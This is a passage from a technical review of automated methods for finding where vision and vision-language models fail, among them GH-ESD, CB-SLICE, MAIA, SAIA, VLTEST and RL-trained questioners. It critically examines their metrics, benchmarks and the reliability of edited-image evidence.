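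Ghosh and colleagues tried this on a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, using sentences from a separate collection of radiology reports. Many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, the same drains that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found by hand. The classifier's accuracy was about 98% on images that LADDER labeled as showing a tube and 31% on the rest.

The true gap is probably smaller. LADDER classifies images as with or without a tube from the audited model's own features, using sentences chosen because they separate successes from failures, so it will tend to put failures in the "no tube" group whether or not there is a tube. Elsewhere, Ghosh and colleagues report that a classifier trained in the ordinary way was 60% accurate on patients without tubes. Retraining its last layer using LADDER's hypotheses raised this to 76%. For abnormal mammograms without calcium deposits,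 the same method raised accuracy from 70% to 76% on one dataset and from 46% to 83% on another.

The text can come from an image's metadata instead of a description. Ghosh and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the records that come with mammograms. It suggested two possible sources of error that a caption would be unlikely to mention: the patient's age and a file setting that determines whether low pixel values appear white or black. When they checked both against the records, they found that the classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients over 70 and the rest, and by 10 points between the two file settings. These gaps are more trustworthy than the one for chest tubes because they are based on recorded values instead of similarity scores.

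LADDER depends on good text about the subject. For everyday photographs, descriptions by LLaVA worked about as well as captions. For chest X-rays, real reports worked better than descriptions by medical vision-language models. In fields with neither reports nor a good captioner, LADDER has little good text to use.

### Asking about each object separately

A detector may find nine pedestrians in a photograph and miss the tenth. Tags for the whole image don't show what was different about the one it missed, so *GH-ESD*, the Apple method from December 2025, examines each object separately. Its units *u* include objects the detector found, objects it missed and false detections. Each unit has an error value ℓ(*u*), for example 1 for a mistake and 0 for a success.

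The hypotheses come from two sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a description of the task and lists situations that could cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". Separately, a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions regions of sample images. A language model collects the attributes and values that recur in these captions, such as "occlusion: by person, by car", and rewrites them as sentences.

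Qwen then receives each image, the position of the object and a hypothesis *h*, and has to answer whether they match. Before the model picks a word, it gives each possible word a raw score *z*. The program uses the scores for "yes" and "no":

$$c^{(h)}(u) = \frac{e^{z(\text{yes})}}{e^{z(\text{yes})} + e^{z(\text{no})}}$$

Equal scores give 0.5, and a "yes" score 2 points higher gives 0.88. Using these scores worked much better than asking the model to state a number or letting it answer "not sure". Qwen processes 1,000 images in about ten seconds on one graphics processor.

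The last step tests whether errors become more common as the match gets stronger. The program keeps units with a score above 0.5, sorts them by score and moves a window *w* along the list. In each window, it fits a straight line that predicts the error from the score. It then takes the steepest slope:

$$\text{Trend}(h) = \max_{w}\;\text{slope}_w\big(c^{(h)}(u),\,\ell(u)\big)$$

It accepts the hypothesis if the slope exceeds 0.2. At a slope of 0.2, the error rate would rise by ten percentage points as the score goes from 0.5 to 1. The idea is that if Qwen matches a hypothesis to objects at random, the errors should show no steady trend.

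The rule is less strict than it sounds, because a single steep window is enough. Suppose five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails only on the last. The slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. The researchers suggest a minimum window of five units, so one chance error could cause a false hypothesis to be accepted. The rule can also miss a real failure if, for example, the detector fails on 60% of the matches but they all score about 0.99, which leaves no trend to find.

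The researchers also tried a stricter test, which requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5. Its F1 score was 0.78, against 0.77 for the slope rule. The slope rule's F1 was on average only 3.7% better than that of a simple error-rate threshold, so most of GH-ESD's advantage must come from something other than the slope rule.

### What a sentence keeps and separate tags lose

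One of GH-ESD's hypotheses is "bicycle partially occluded by a person". An invented example shows why separate tags have trouble with it:

| Picture | Object | Partly hidden | Person present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rider's legs cover part of the bicycle | bicycle | yes | yes |
| A parked car covers part of the bicycle and someone walks past | bicycle | yes | yes |
| A bush covers part of the bicycle and its owner stands nearby | bicycle | yes | yes |

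Only the first picture fits the sentence, but all three have the same tags. The tags record that something hides the bicycle and that a person is present, but not that the person hides it. If a detector missed 60% of bicycles like the first and 20% of bicycles like the other two, a slice with equal numbers of all three kinds would show an error rate of 33%, well below the 60% for bicycles hidden by a person.

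Adding an attribute for what hides the object would solve this case, and GH-ESD's region captions produce such values. But each relation needs its own attribute, which a person or a model has to think of. A failure such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck" is even harder to break down into tags.

To compare methods on such failures, the Apple researchers built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model and pooled the errors. Three senior researchers studied them and defined 21 slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours checking the relevant objects against the definitions and correcting their boxes and outlines. The researchers then replaced all errors outside the defined slices with correct answers, so GESD can't test whether a method finds a failure that nobody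 defined.

| Precision on GESD (detection) | GH-ESD | HiBug2 | HiBug | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at 5 | 0.78 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| at 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| at 20 | 0.66 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The researchers ran HiBug2 with two language models and adapted HiBug and FACTS in ways they weren't designed for. GH-ESD's lead at 10 is about 21 correct images out of 210. At 5, it has almost no lead over the better version of HiBug2.

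The outputs differ much more in length. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, which an engineer can read in an afternoon. Of these, 74% matched a true slice, and together they covered 90% of the true slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched, and they covered 71%. Gemini judged the matches and had also helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured its own wording.

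Most of GH-ESD's precision comes from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses from this source alone reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, almost the same as HiBug2, although Gemini was given neither the images nor the errors. Hypotheses from the region captions alone reached 0.21, and both sources together reached 0.73. The three experts probably defined the kinds of slices that a language model can guess from general knowledge.

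A description can score well on precision at 10 if it finds the right pictures, even when it gives the wrong reason for the failure. The closest match to the slice of people missed inside cars was "out of focus person", which scored 0.9. In the segmentation test, "airplanes with custom paint jobs" scored 0.9 on a slice where the real problem was that something partly hid the aeroplane. GH-ESD also had clear successes, including perfect scores on babies' faces and on dumpsters mistaken for trucks.

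The researchers also tried to fix a detector's problem with partly hidden bicycles. Fine-tuning on all training images with bicycles raised its score for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images that matched the hypothesis raised it to 33.6. But the second run also used a learning rate five times as high, so the extra weighting may not explain the whole difference.

### Looking inside a model built on concepts

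All these methods rely on another model to describe the images. Konforti and colleagues object to this, and their method, CB-SLICE (May 2026), uses the audited model's own concepts instead. It works on a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

CB-SLICE starts with the misclassified images and looks for the concepts that have the most influence on the answer. For concept *i*, with predicted probability *ĉ*<sub>i</sub>, the program sets the concept to absent and then to present, and measures how much the predicted class probabilities *ŷ* change:

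$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big) + \hat c_i\,D\big(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y\big)$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Konforti and colleagues call the highest-scoring concepts "error-prone", but *T* measures only a concept's influence, not whether the model predicted it correctly.

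The program then groups the misclassified images by their scores for these concepts, using a mixture model similar to Domino's. It names each group after the concepts that would most affect an image's membership if they changed. Comparing these concepts with their true labels shows which ones the model got wrong.

In one slice, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and nearly all of those next to a lake are. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain the errors. In other slices, the model gets all the important concepts right but the class wrong, usually because that combination of concepts is rare in the training data. Adding examples of the combination addresses those errors, whereas the landbird errors require better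 recognition of size.

| Precision at 10 | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Sums of two digits | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

These figures are for models whose two parts were trained together, and they are hard to compare with figures from other papers. The GH-ESD paper, for example, lists Domino at 1.00 on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, where few birds appear on the "wrong" background, which probably made the slices harder to find.

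The method needs labels for every concept that might matter, which for Waterbirds meant 112 concepts describing the birds, plus the background. It also works only on concept bottleneck models. An engineer with an ordinary classifier would have to build a concept model on top of it, and the audit would then apply to the new model.

### Keeping a person in the analysis

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) audits object detectors and lets an engineer question and correct the results. Like methods that group images before describing them, it groups errors by embeddings of the object and its surroundings, but it also writes a separate explanation of each error, which the user can search.

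LLaVA first answers fixed questions about the object, anything blocking it, the weather and the lighting. GPT-3.5 can then ask follow-up questions for up to ten rounds before writing an explanation that names the likely cause. For each group, the program removes the explanations least like the rest, and GPT-3.5 summarises the others.

Six engineers and researchers who had worked on driver-assistance systems tried VISLIX. One noticed a dense cluster of errors that it hadn't marked as a slice. He selected the cluster and found people with horses, for whom the detector's precision was only 0.32. Yan and colleagues also compared VISLIX with an earlier tool that tags the objects in each image. The earlier tool grouped all the pictures with motorcycles, while VISLIX picked out cases where the detector mistook a motorcycle for a car or where a motorcycle hid the car.

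Another engineer wondered whether snow was a problem and searched for "Car in the snow weather". He selected five false detections and eight missed cars, and VISLIX calculated a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, so it must have counted only three correct detections. VISLIX writes explanations only for errors, so a search can't return cars in snow that the detector found correctly. The tool adds correct detections only if their embeddings are close to those of the errors. The detector may have found many other cars in snow, so these figures don't show that snow makes the detector less accurate.

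Some explanations were wrong. According to one summary, the dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it had more likely found only part of a dog lying among them. Most of the individual explanations were right about this, so the mistake probably arose when GPT-3.5 summarised them. Two participants found the explanations superficial. VISLIX lets users rewrite them, and participants who looked at the pictures found causes that the text had missed. In a group of errors at airports, for example, one participant noticed that the detector had correctly found cars that the dataset's labellers had overlooked.

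## Agents that propose, test and revise hypotheses

Most of the methods described so far take a set of errors or a list of attributes, produce hypotheses and stop. If a hypothesis is wrong or too broad, a person has to notice and start again. An agent can instead work in a loop, using the failures it has already found to guide its search for more and revising a hypothesis when a test contradicts it.

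### A person steers the search

A person directs the search in AdaVision, the interactive tool that Gao and colleagues compared with Domino. The user types a topic such as "stop sign". The program uses CLIP to fetch the closest pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, and runs the audited model on them. The user then marks a few results as passes, failures or off-topic.

For the next round, the program takes up to three of the marked pictures, preferring failures, and combines their CLIP vectors into one image vector *q*<sub>I</sub>. It then mixes this with the topic's text vector *q*<sub>T</sub>:

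$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_I + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_T$$

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The program searches by the text alone when λ is 1 and by the pictures alone when λ is 0. If the detector missed three stop signs that were partly covered in snow, the next search will tend to return more snowy stop signs, even if the user never typed "snow". The user can then rename the topic to match.

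A small classifier moves likely failures to the top of the results, and is retrained after every round, which takes less than a second. GPT-3 suggests new topics by answering requests such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign". Its prompt also includes the topics that have caused the most failures so far, to get it to suggest similar ones.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen of them audited the classifier ViT-H/14, 16 audited Google's commercial object detector, and eight audited a captioner. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a text-only search version. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found two or more failure modes with it, compared with one person using the text-only version.

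They found that ViT-H/14 wrongly identified microwaves on kitchen counters, and cauldrons in pictures with witch hats. Google's detector missed bicycles and stop signs partly hidden by snow.

The plain version lacked the topic suggestions, the automatic sorting and the adaptive search, so we can't tell from the study which of these helped. In a separate comparison on 12 topics, the adaptive search alone found more failures in 100 pictures than a text search did, although one of the researchers labelled all the pictures. Even with the full tool, 28 of the 40 participants found fewer than two failure modes.

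The researchers then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 topics that people had found with AdaVision. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six classes:

| Accuracy (%) on | Before | Ordinary pictures | AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the 30 topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Google pictures of the same topics | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
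| Control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

The control topics test whether the classifier improved just by avoiding a label. It could stop wrongly predicting microwaves behind bananas by rarely answering "microwave" at all, so one control topic was microwaves in kitchens. Accuracy on the control topics didn't fall. But training on ordinary pictures produced about half of the improvement on the 30 topics, so only the other half came from knowing where the model failed.

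AdaVision can find only what CLIP can retrieve. Gao and colleagues warn that retrieval gets worse as topic names become more complicated, especially when the names describe several relations between things. They also expect retrieval to work poorly on medical and satellite images.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which uses a vision-language model, GPT-4V, to choose each experiment. GPT-4V receives a question about the audited model, such as when it fails to recognise labradors, and writes a short Python program to investigate. The program runs and returns pictures and scores, which GPT-4V uses to write the next program, and this repeats until GPT-4V has an answer.

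Its programs can call on these tools:

- a search for the 15 ImageNet photographs that produce the strongest response
- Stable Diffusion, to generate new pictures from text
- InstructPix2Pix, to edit a picture according to an instruction
- a second copy of GPT-4V, to describe pictures or summarise what they share
- a log of earlier experiments

The second copy doesn't see the earlier experiments. This is meant to limit confirmation bias, since a model that has already proposed a hypothesis may interpret an ambiguous picture as supporting it.

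Rott Shaham and colleagues designed MAIA mainly to describe what single neurons in a vision network respond to. To test it, they built 85 artificial neurons whose true descriptions they knew. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions 73% of the time over those of MILAN, an earlier method that makes a single pass over example images. MAIA did about as well as human experts with the same tools, with judges preferring its descriptions 53% of the time.

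MAIA can also examine a classifier if its output for one class is treated as a neuron. The researchers asked MAIA to find pictures from various ImageNet classes for which ResNet-152 gave the correct class a low probability. It reported that ResNet-152 favoured certain kinds of picture in some classes and behaved uniformly in others, such as flagpoles. The researchers call the experiment exploratory and say it found only broad categories of failure. They give examples but no success rate.

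The researchers tested whether MAIA could help remove a shortcut. A ResNet-18 had learned to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed had its own kind of background. On test pictures with different backgrounds, its accuracy was 73.1%. The researchers selected the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and had MAIA experiment on each one. MAIA classified 22 of them as responding to a breed regardless of the background. A new final layer that used only those 22 neurons was 83.7% accurate, although its training data still had the misleading backgrounds. A standard statistical method for choosing 22 neurons gave 75.7% accuracy with the same data and 86.5% with balanced data, which MAIA didn't have.

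The quality of MAIA's experiments depended on its tools. InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object or removed the wrong one, so the researchers told MAIA to request replacements instead, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. Switching from Stable Diffusion to DALL-E 3, a better image generator, improved MAIA's descriptions of neurons. MAIA also drew conclusions from too few pictures and showed confirmation bias despite the second copy of GPT-4V, so a person still had to supervise it. *AnyBottle* (2026) later used MAIA to label visual concepts, with a shortened prompt for models that run locally and a limit of 25 rounds.

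### An agent that checks its own conclusion

MAIA stops once it judges its answer good enough, but its successor, SAIA, can stop only after its answer passes a test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent and has tools similar to MAIA's but built on newer models.

SAIA begins much as MAIA does, by looking at high-scoring photographs, listing hypotheses, and generating or editing pictures to test them. When it reaches a conclusion, such as "the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings", a separate language model writes 20 prompts for an image generator, ten describing teddy bears in educational settings and ten describing them elsewhere. Everything else is supposed to vary freely within each group. The program scores the resulting 20 pictures with the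 audited model and compares the two groups' averages.

If the averages are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it uses the pictures, their scores and ten high-scoring photographs to look for a better explanation. In the teddy bear example, the highest-scoring pictures showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis from educational settings to contact with a child. Most runs end after two to four rounds. After ten rounds without success, SAIA returns the hypothesis that best matched the model's scores. Ten rounds cost about $3 and take roughly two to three hours.

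The check can reject a conclusion, but passing it doesn't prove that the named attribute is the cause, because images that differ in that attribute may also differ in others. For example, pictures of classrooms contain more children than pictures of shelves.

### 130 models with a known reliance

To find out how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues needed models with a known answer. They didn't train them. Instead, they joined an object detector to a second model that checks for an attribute. A bird detector that relies on beaches, for example, first looks for a bird and then for a beach. If *O*(*x*) is the object detector's score for image *x*, the combined model returns

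$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{a low random score} & \text{if there is no bird}\\ O(x) & \text{if there is a bird on a beach}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if there is a bird elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

The number α sets the strength of the reliance. Li and colleagues write that they multiply the score by α, but they also state that a higher α means a stronger reliance, which is true only if they multiply by 1 − α. On this reading, a bird away from the beach keeps 10% of its score in their strong setting (α = 0.9) and 50% in their weak setting (α = 0.5).

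They built 130 such models, covering 18 kinds of reliance: five colours, two materials, six settings, the age or gender of a person in the picture (two values each), and the object's state, such as an open umbrella. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, checks for most of the attributes.

The *predictiveness score* measures how well a description predicts the combined model's behaviour. A language model uses the description to write prompts for ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score is the share of these 20 predictions that are correct. If nine of the first ten pictures score high and seven of the second ten score low, the predictiveness score is 16/20, or 0.8.

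SAIA's average predictiveness rose over successive rounds and approached that of the true description. By the end, SAIA scored higher than a MILAN-style single pass and a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. It scored lower when the reliance was weak, and when the planted preference for age or gender contradicted the usual stereotype.

This measure favours SAIA because it closely resembles the test that SAIA uses to decide whether to continue. Li and colleagues also included a fairer baseline, which ran ten MAIA-style agents independently and kept the most predictive description. SAIA still did better, so revising a hypothesis seems to help more than making ten separate attempts.

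SAIA's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. When the reliance was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time against each of the three rivals, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA would score 60% if it always won on a fifth of the models and won half the time on the rest, so the self-check may help a lot with a few models and make little difference to the others.

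### Two attributes at once

Li and colleagues also built ten models that rely on two attributes. Five require both, such as a bench detector that gives a full score only to wooden benches on a beach. The other five require only one, so either a wooden bench or a bench on a beach gets a full score.

| Attributes found | SAIA, both needed | MAIA, both needed | SAIA, either enough | MAIA, either enough |
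|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| One | 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Neither | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

Each column covers only five models, so each model accounts for 20%. Even so, SAIA clearly did better when the model needed both attributes. If SAIA guesses only "wooden", some of the wooden benches it tests will be away from the beach and score low, so it can infer that its guess is incomplete.

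Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA struggles with detectors that respond to either of two attributes because it stops after finding one. That can explain only one of its four misses, since it found neither attribute in the other three. A more likely reason is that changing one attribute at a time can hide the effect. If the agent starts with a wooden bench on a beach and changes the wood to metal, the score stays high because of the beach. The agent has to remove both attributes to see a drop. For the bench detector, SAIA concluded that the model preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, which is related to both attributes but includes neither.

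A model that has learned several shortcuts for the same class may behave like this, and an audit that edits one property at a time, as LANCE does, could miss all of them.

### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA also examined two models in wide use. For CLIP, the score was the cosine between a picture and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". For the detector YOLOv8, it was the detection score. According to SAIA, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and prefers bikers seen from behind or at 45 degrees. Li and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in real photographs:

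| Average score with / without the attribute | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

They take this as strong support for SAIA's conclusions, because every difference is in the same direction in both columns. For CLIP, however, the differences are smaller in real photographs, and the one for wine glasses almost disappears. It's also unclear whether the results for teachers and scientists are faults. Without the classroom, a picture of a teacher usually just shows an adult, and a person would also be less sure that it showed a teacher.

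The pedestrian result matters more, because a car has to detect people who cross the road away from crosswalks. The difference in real photographs is also very large. But pedestrians on crosswalks may be closer to the camera or less hidden than other pedestrians, and comparing separate photographs can't rule this out. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a better test.

SAIA's results, like LANCE's Δ*p*, show changes in a model's score, which are not necessarily errors. Li and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether a model's reliance on an attribute is harmful.

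Another experiment tested how SAIA handles a faulty tool. Half of its requests to the image generator were replaced with an empty prompt, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials and either changed its approach or ignored the bad pictures. A fixed sequence of steps without such a check would have counted those pictures as evidence.

### Training a model to ask hard questions

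A vision-language model that answers questions can get one question right and another wrong about the same picture, so the auditor has to search through questions as well as images. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a model to do this. (Theirs is a different team from the Jain and colleagues who looked for directions of failure in CLIP space.)

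Their system has a questioner, the audited model, and a verifier, all of them vision-language models. The questioner looks at a photograph and writes two questions, the audited model answers, and the verifier judges both the questions and the answers. A question is valid if it is grammatical, asks one thing, depends on the picture and has a clear answer. The questioner then receives a reward:

$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{form}})\,V\,(1-C) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

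*V* is 1 if the question is valid and *C* is 1 if the answer is correct, so only a valid question with a wrong answer gets a reward. The two δ terms increase the reward for new kinds of question. δ<sub>meaning</sub> is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier question about the same picture that the model got wrong. δ<sub>form</sub> is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words.

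Suppose both λs are 1 and nine stored questions already start with "How many". A successful question that also starts with "How many" and has a similarity of 0.7 to an earlier question gets a reward of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A successful question with a new opening and a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. A question that the model answers correctly gets 0, and an invalid question gets −1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the questioner's weights to make high-reward questions more likely.

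The researchers used 1,000 everyday photographs from COCO. In the main experiment, the questioner and the audited model both started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, but only the questioner changed:

| Method | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Distinct skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on existing hard questions | 83.9% | 37.0% | 99 |
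| Repeatedly fine-tuned on its own successes | 88.4% | 38.4% | 103 |
| ConMe, a prompting method | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 109 |

Jain and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the failure rate from 39.9% to 47.6%. It also raised the number of skills that the questions tested, such as reading signs or comparing parts, from 109 to 126. In their conclusion, they mistakenly describe this 16% increase in skills as an increase in failures.

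The two methods that use reinforcement learning tested 11 skills that none of the others did, including damage detection and tracing how connectors join, and the audited model failed about half of those questions. The other methods tested six skills that these two missed, and the model failed about 28% of those questions. A skill counted as tested only if a method asked more than 20 questions about it, so the other methods may have asked about some of the 11 less often.

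The δ terms were essential for variety. Without them, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner kept reusing a few kinds of question that had already caused failures. A high failure rate can therefore mean that an auditor keeps exploiting one weakness.

Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers and agreed with human raters 75% of the time, which leaves a lot of disagreement compared with a gain of less than eight points. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference between methods rather than create one, but the trained questioner writes longer and more complicated questions, which may also be harder to judge. The researchers report that their human study confirmed the gain. One of the trained questioner's questions asks for the traffic light that is immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. Few users would ask such a question, so a failure on it may matter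 less than a failure on a simple one.

Larger models failed less often. With the same small questioner, the failure rate was 44.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 29.4% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. A larger questioner raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate to 39.0%. All three audited models shared some weaknesses, particularly in reading signs and recognising logos. All of these models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the rates are probably a poor guide to how often those models fail.

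Unlike SAIA, the questioner never outputs a hypothesis. It stores what it learns about the audited model in its weights, where nobody can read it. To get a list of weaknesses, the researchers had another model identify the skills each question requires, grouped similar skills and had a language model label the groups.

### Changing the picture and the question together

*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) looks for failures that appear only when the picture and the text both change. It starts with an example that the audited model gets right and makes many variants of the picture and of the text. To vary the picture, it uses a network to encode the image as a 32 × 32 grid of codes, then replaces the most common codes with others, which alters colours and textures. It varies the text by paraphrasing and substituting words.

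In one case, the model correctly answered that some doughnuts were brown. It gave the same answer when the program either slightly changed their shading or reworded the question, but answered "yellow" when the program did both.

Each such failure comes with four tests: the original picture and text, the new picture with the old text, the old picture with the new text, and both changes together. A vision-language model first judges whether the right answer is still the same, without seeing the audited model's answer, and then whether that answer is wrong. A joint failure counts only if the audited model is right in both single-change tests and wrong in the combined one.

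In the main experiment, this happened 91 to 197 times per 1,000 combined tests, depending on the task and the audited model. Human raters agreed with 89% to 95% of a sample of these verdicts. The rate was 112 to 250 per 1,000 on four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Duan and colleagues also asked whether the two changes really interact. Let the *margin* η be the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave in the combined test. If the effects of the two changes simply add up, the margin after both should be

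$$\tilde\eta = \eta_{\text{picture}} + \eta_{\text{text}} - \eta_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose the margin is 3 for the original, 1 after the picture changes and 1.5 after the text changes. The predicted margin after both changes is then 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5, so two changes that are harmless on their own are enough to produce the error without any interaction. The researchers count an interaction only when the predicted margin is positive but the model still fails. They found this in 16.5% of the joint failures for which they could calculate the predicted margin. In the rest, each change weakened the right answer, and the combined effect was enough to cause the error.

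The search uses feedback in a limited way. It tests single changes first, then prioritizes pairs in which neither change caused an error alone. This raised the average number of joint failures found per 1,000 tests from 122 to 142, mostly by avoiding pairs that couldn't count as joint failures.

VLTest also relies on people to name the types of failure. Its main run produced 85,390 joint failures from only 100 starting examples for each of six task-model combinations. That is about 142 failures per example, so many are probably near-copies of one another. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 180 by hand. The most common type was linking an attribute to the wrong thing or confusing one thing with another (52 cases), followed by errors about position and other relations (46).

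## Checking that a reported failure is real

All of these methods report that the audited model fails in a particular way, and the report can be wrong. If the evidence comes from edited pictures, the image editor may have caused the failure. If it comes from a group of mistakes on real photographs, the description of the group may be false even though every mistake is genuine.

### What else an edit can change

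Suppose an editor moves a dog sled from snow to a beach, and the classifier stops recognising it. The new background may be the reason. But the editor may also have changed the shape of the dogs, left blurred patches that confuse the classifier, or removed the sled. If the sled is gone, the original label is wrong and the classifier is right to give a different answer.

LANCE sometimes made such mistakes. It removed the typewriter from a "space bar" picture and tried to make a howler monkey purple, a colour the animal never has. Prabhu and colleagues found that such faults were rare, but even a small number can produce a drop of a few points.

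In their human study, raters thought that the original label was still plausible for 95% of the edited pictures. ResNet-50 had recognised 79.9% of the original photographs. Suppose that the other 5% of edits removed the true class, that they affected easy and hard photographs alike, and that ResNet-50 got all of those pictures wrong but did as well as before on the rest. Its accuracy would then be

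$$0.95 \times 79.9\% = 75.9\%$$

or 4 points lower. The actual drop was 5.8 points, so label errors could explain up to about 4 of them. This is an upper limit, because a classifier that relies on the surroundings may still give the original label after the object has gone. The 5% is also very uncertain. It comes from a sample of 50 pictures, so it amounts to two or three pictures, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. At 15%, label errors could account for the whole drop.

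The published top-five scores, which count how often the right label is among a classifier's five best guesses, are more encouraging for LANCE. LANCE's edits and random word swaps both lowered these scores by an average of 3.2 points across the four models. When only the first guess counted, LANCE's edits lowered the score by 6.1 points and the random swaps by 2.6. If an edit removes an object, the object's label should usually drop out of the top five. The two sets of edits therefore probably removed the object from a similar share of pictures, and LANCE's extra effect on the first guess came from pictures in which the right label lost first place but stayed in the top five.

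Artefacts are common too, at least in older edits. In *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had three people examine each of 783 edits from a public dataset. 85% of the edits followed the instruction, but only 8% did so without any surprises. Serious artefacts, such as stray lines or distorted shapes, appeared in 38% of the edits, and mild ones in another 57%. People noticed six differences per edit on average.

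Yosef and colleagues also asked vision-language models to inspect the edits. GPT-4o described the main change correctly in 39% of cases, more often than any other model they tried. It found only 12% of the differences that people had listed, and 60% of the differences it reported matched nothing on their lists. GPT-4o is old by now, and newer models should do better. But an auditor who asks a model whether anything else changed should first test it on edits that people have checked.

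### When the search exploits the classifier

There is another risk when a program uses the audited model to choose the edit. Many such programs look for the smallest realistic change that alters the model's answer. If *f* is positive when the model gives the original answer, *d* measures how far the picture has changed, and *M* is the set of realistic pictures, the program solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad\text{with}\quad f(x') < 0 \;\text{ and }\; x' \in M$$

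Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, warn that even a realistic edited picture may be an *adversarial example*, in which faint details that mean nothing to people flip the model's answer. Someone may see slightly darker hair in the edited picture and conclude that the model relies on hair colour, when the faint details changed its answer.

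Small irregularities in the classifier are more likely to affect Luo and colleagues' system than LANCE, which chooses its edits without using the classifier. Bender and colleagues reduce the influence of these irregularities by training a smoother copy of the classifier and using it to guide the search. The search stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes.

### Controls for edited pictures

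Each of the usual controls can detect some of these faults and miss others:

| Control | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the photograph without an edit | Damage from the editor's processing | Damage that occurs only when something changes |
| Make random edits | Damage that editing does in general | Faults peculiar to the edits under test |
| Have people rate the pictures | A lost class or an obvious extra change | Changes too faint for people to notice |
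| Measure where the pixels changed | Changes in the wrong place | The wrong change in the right place |

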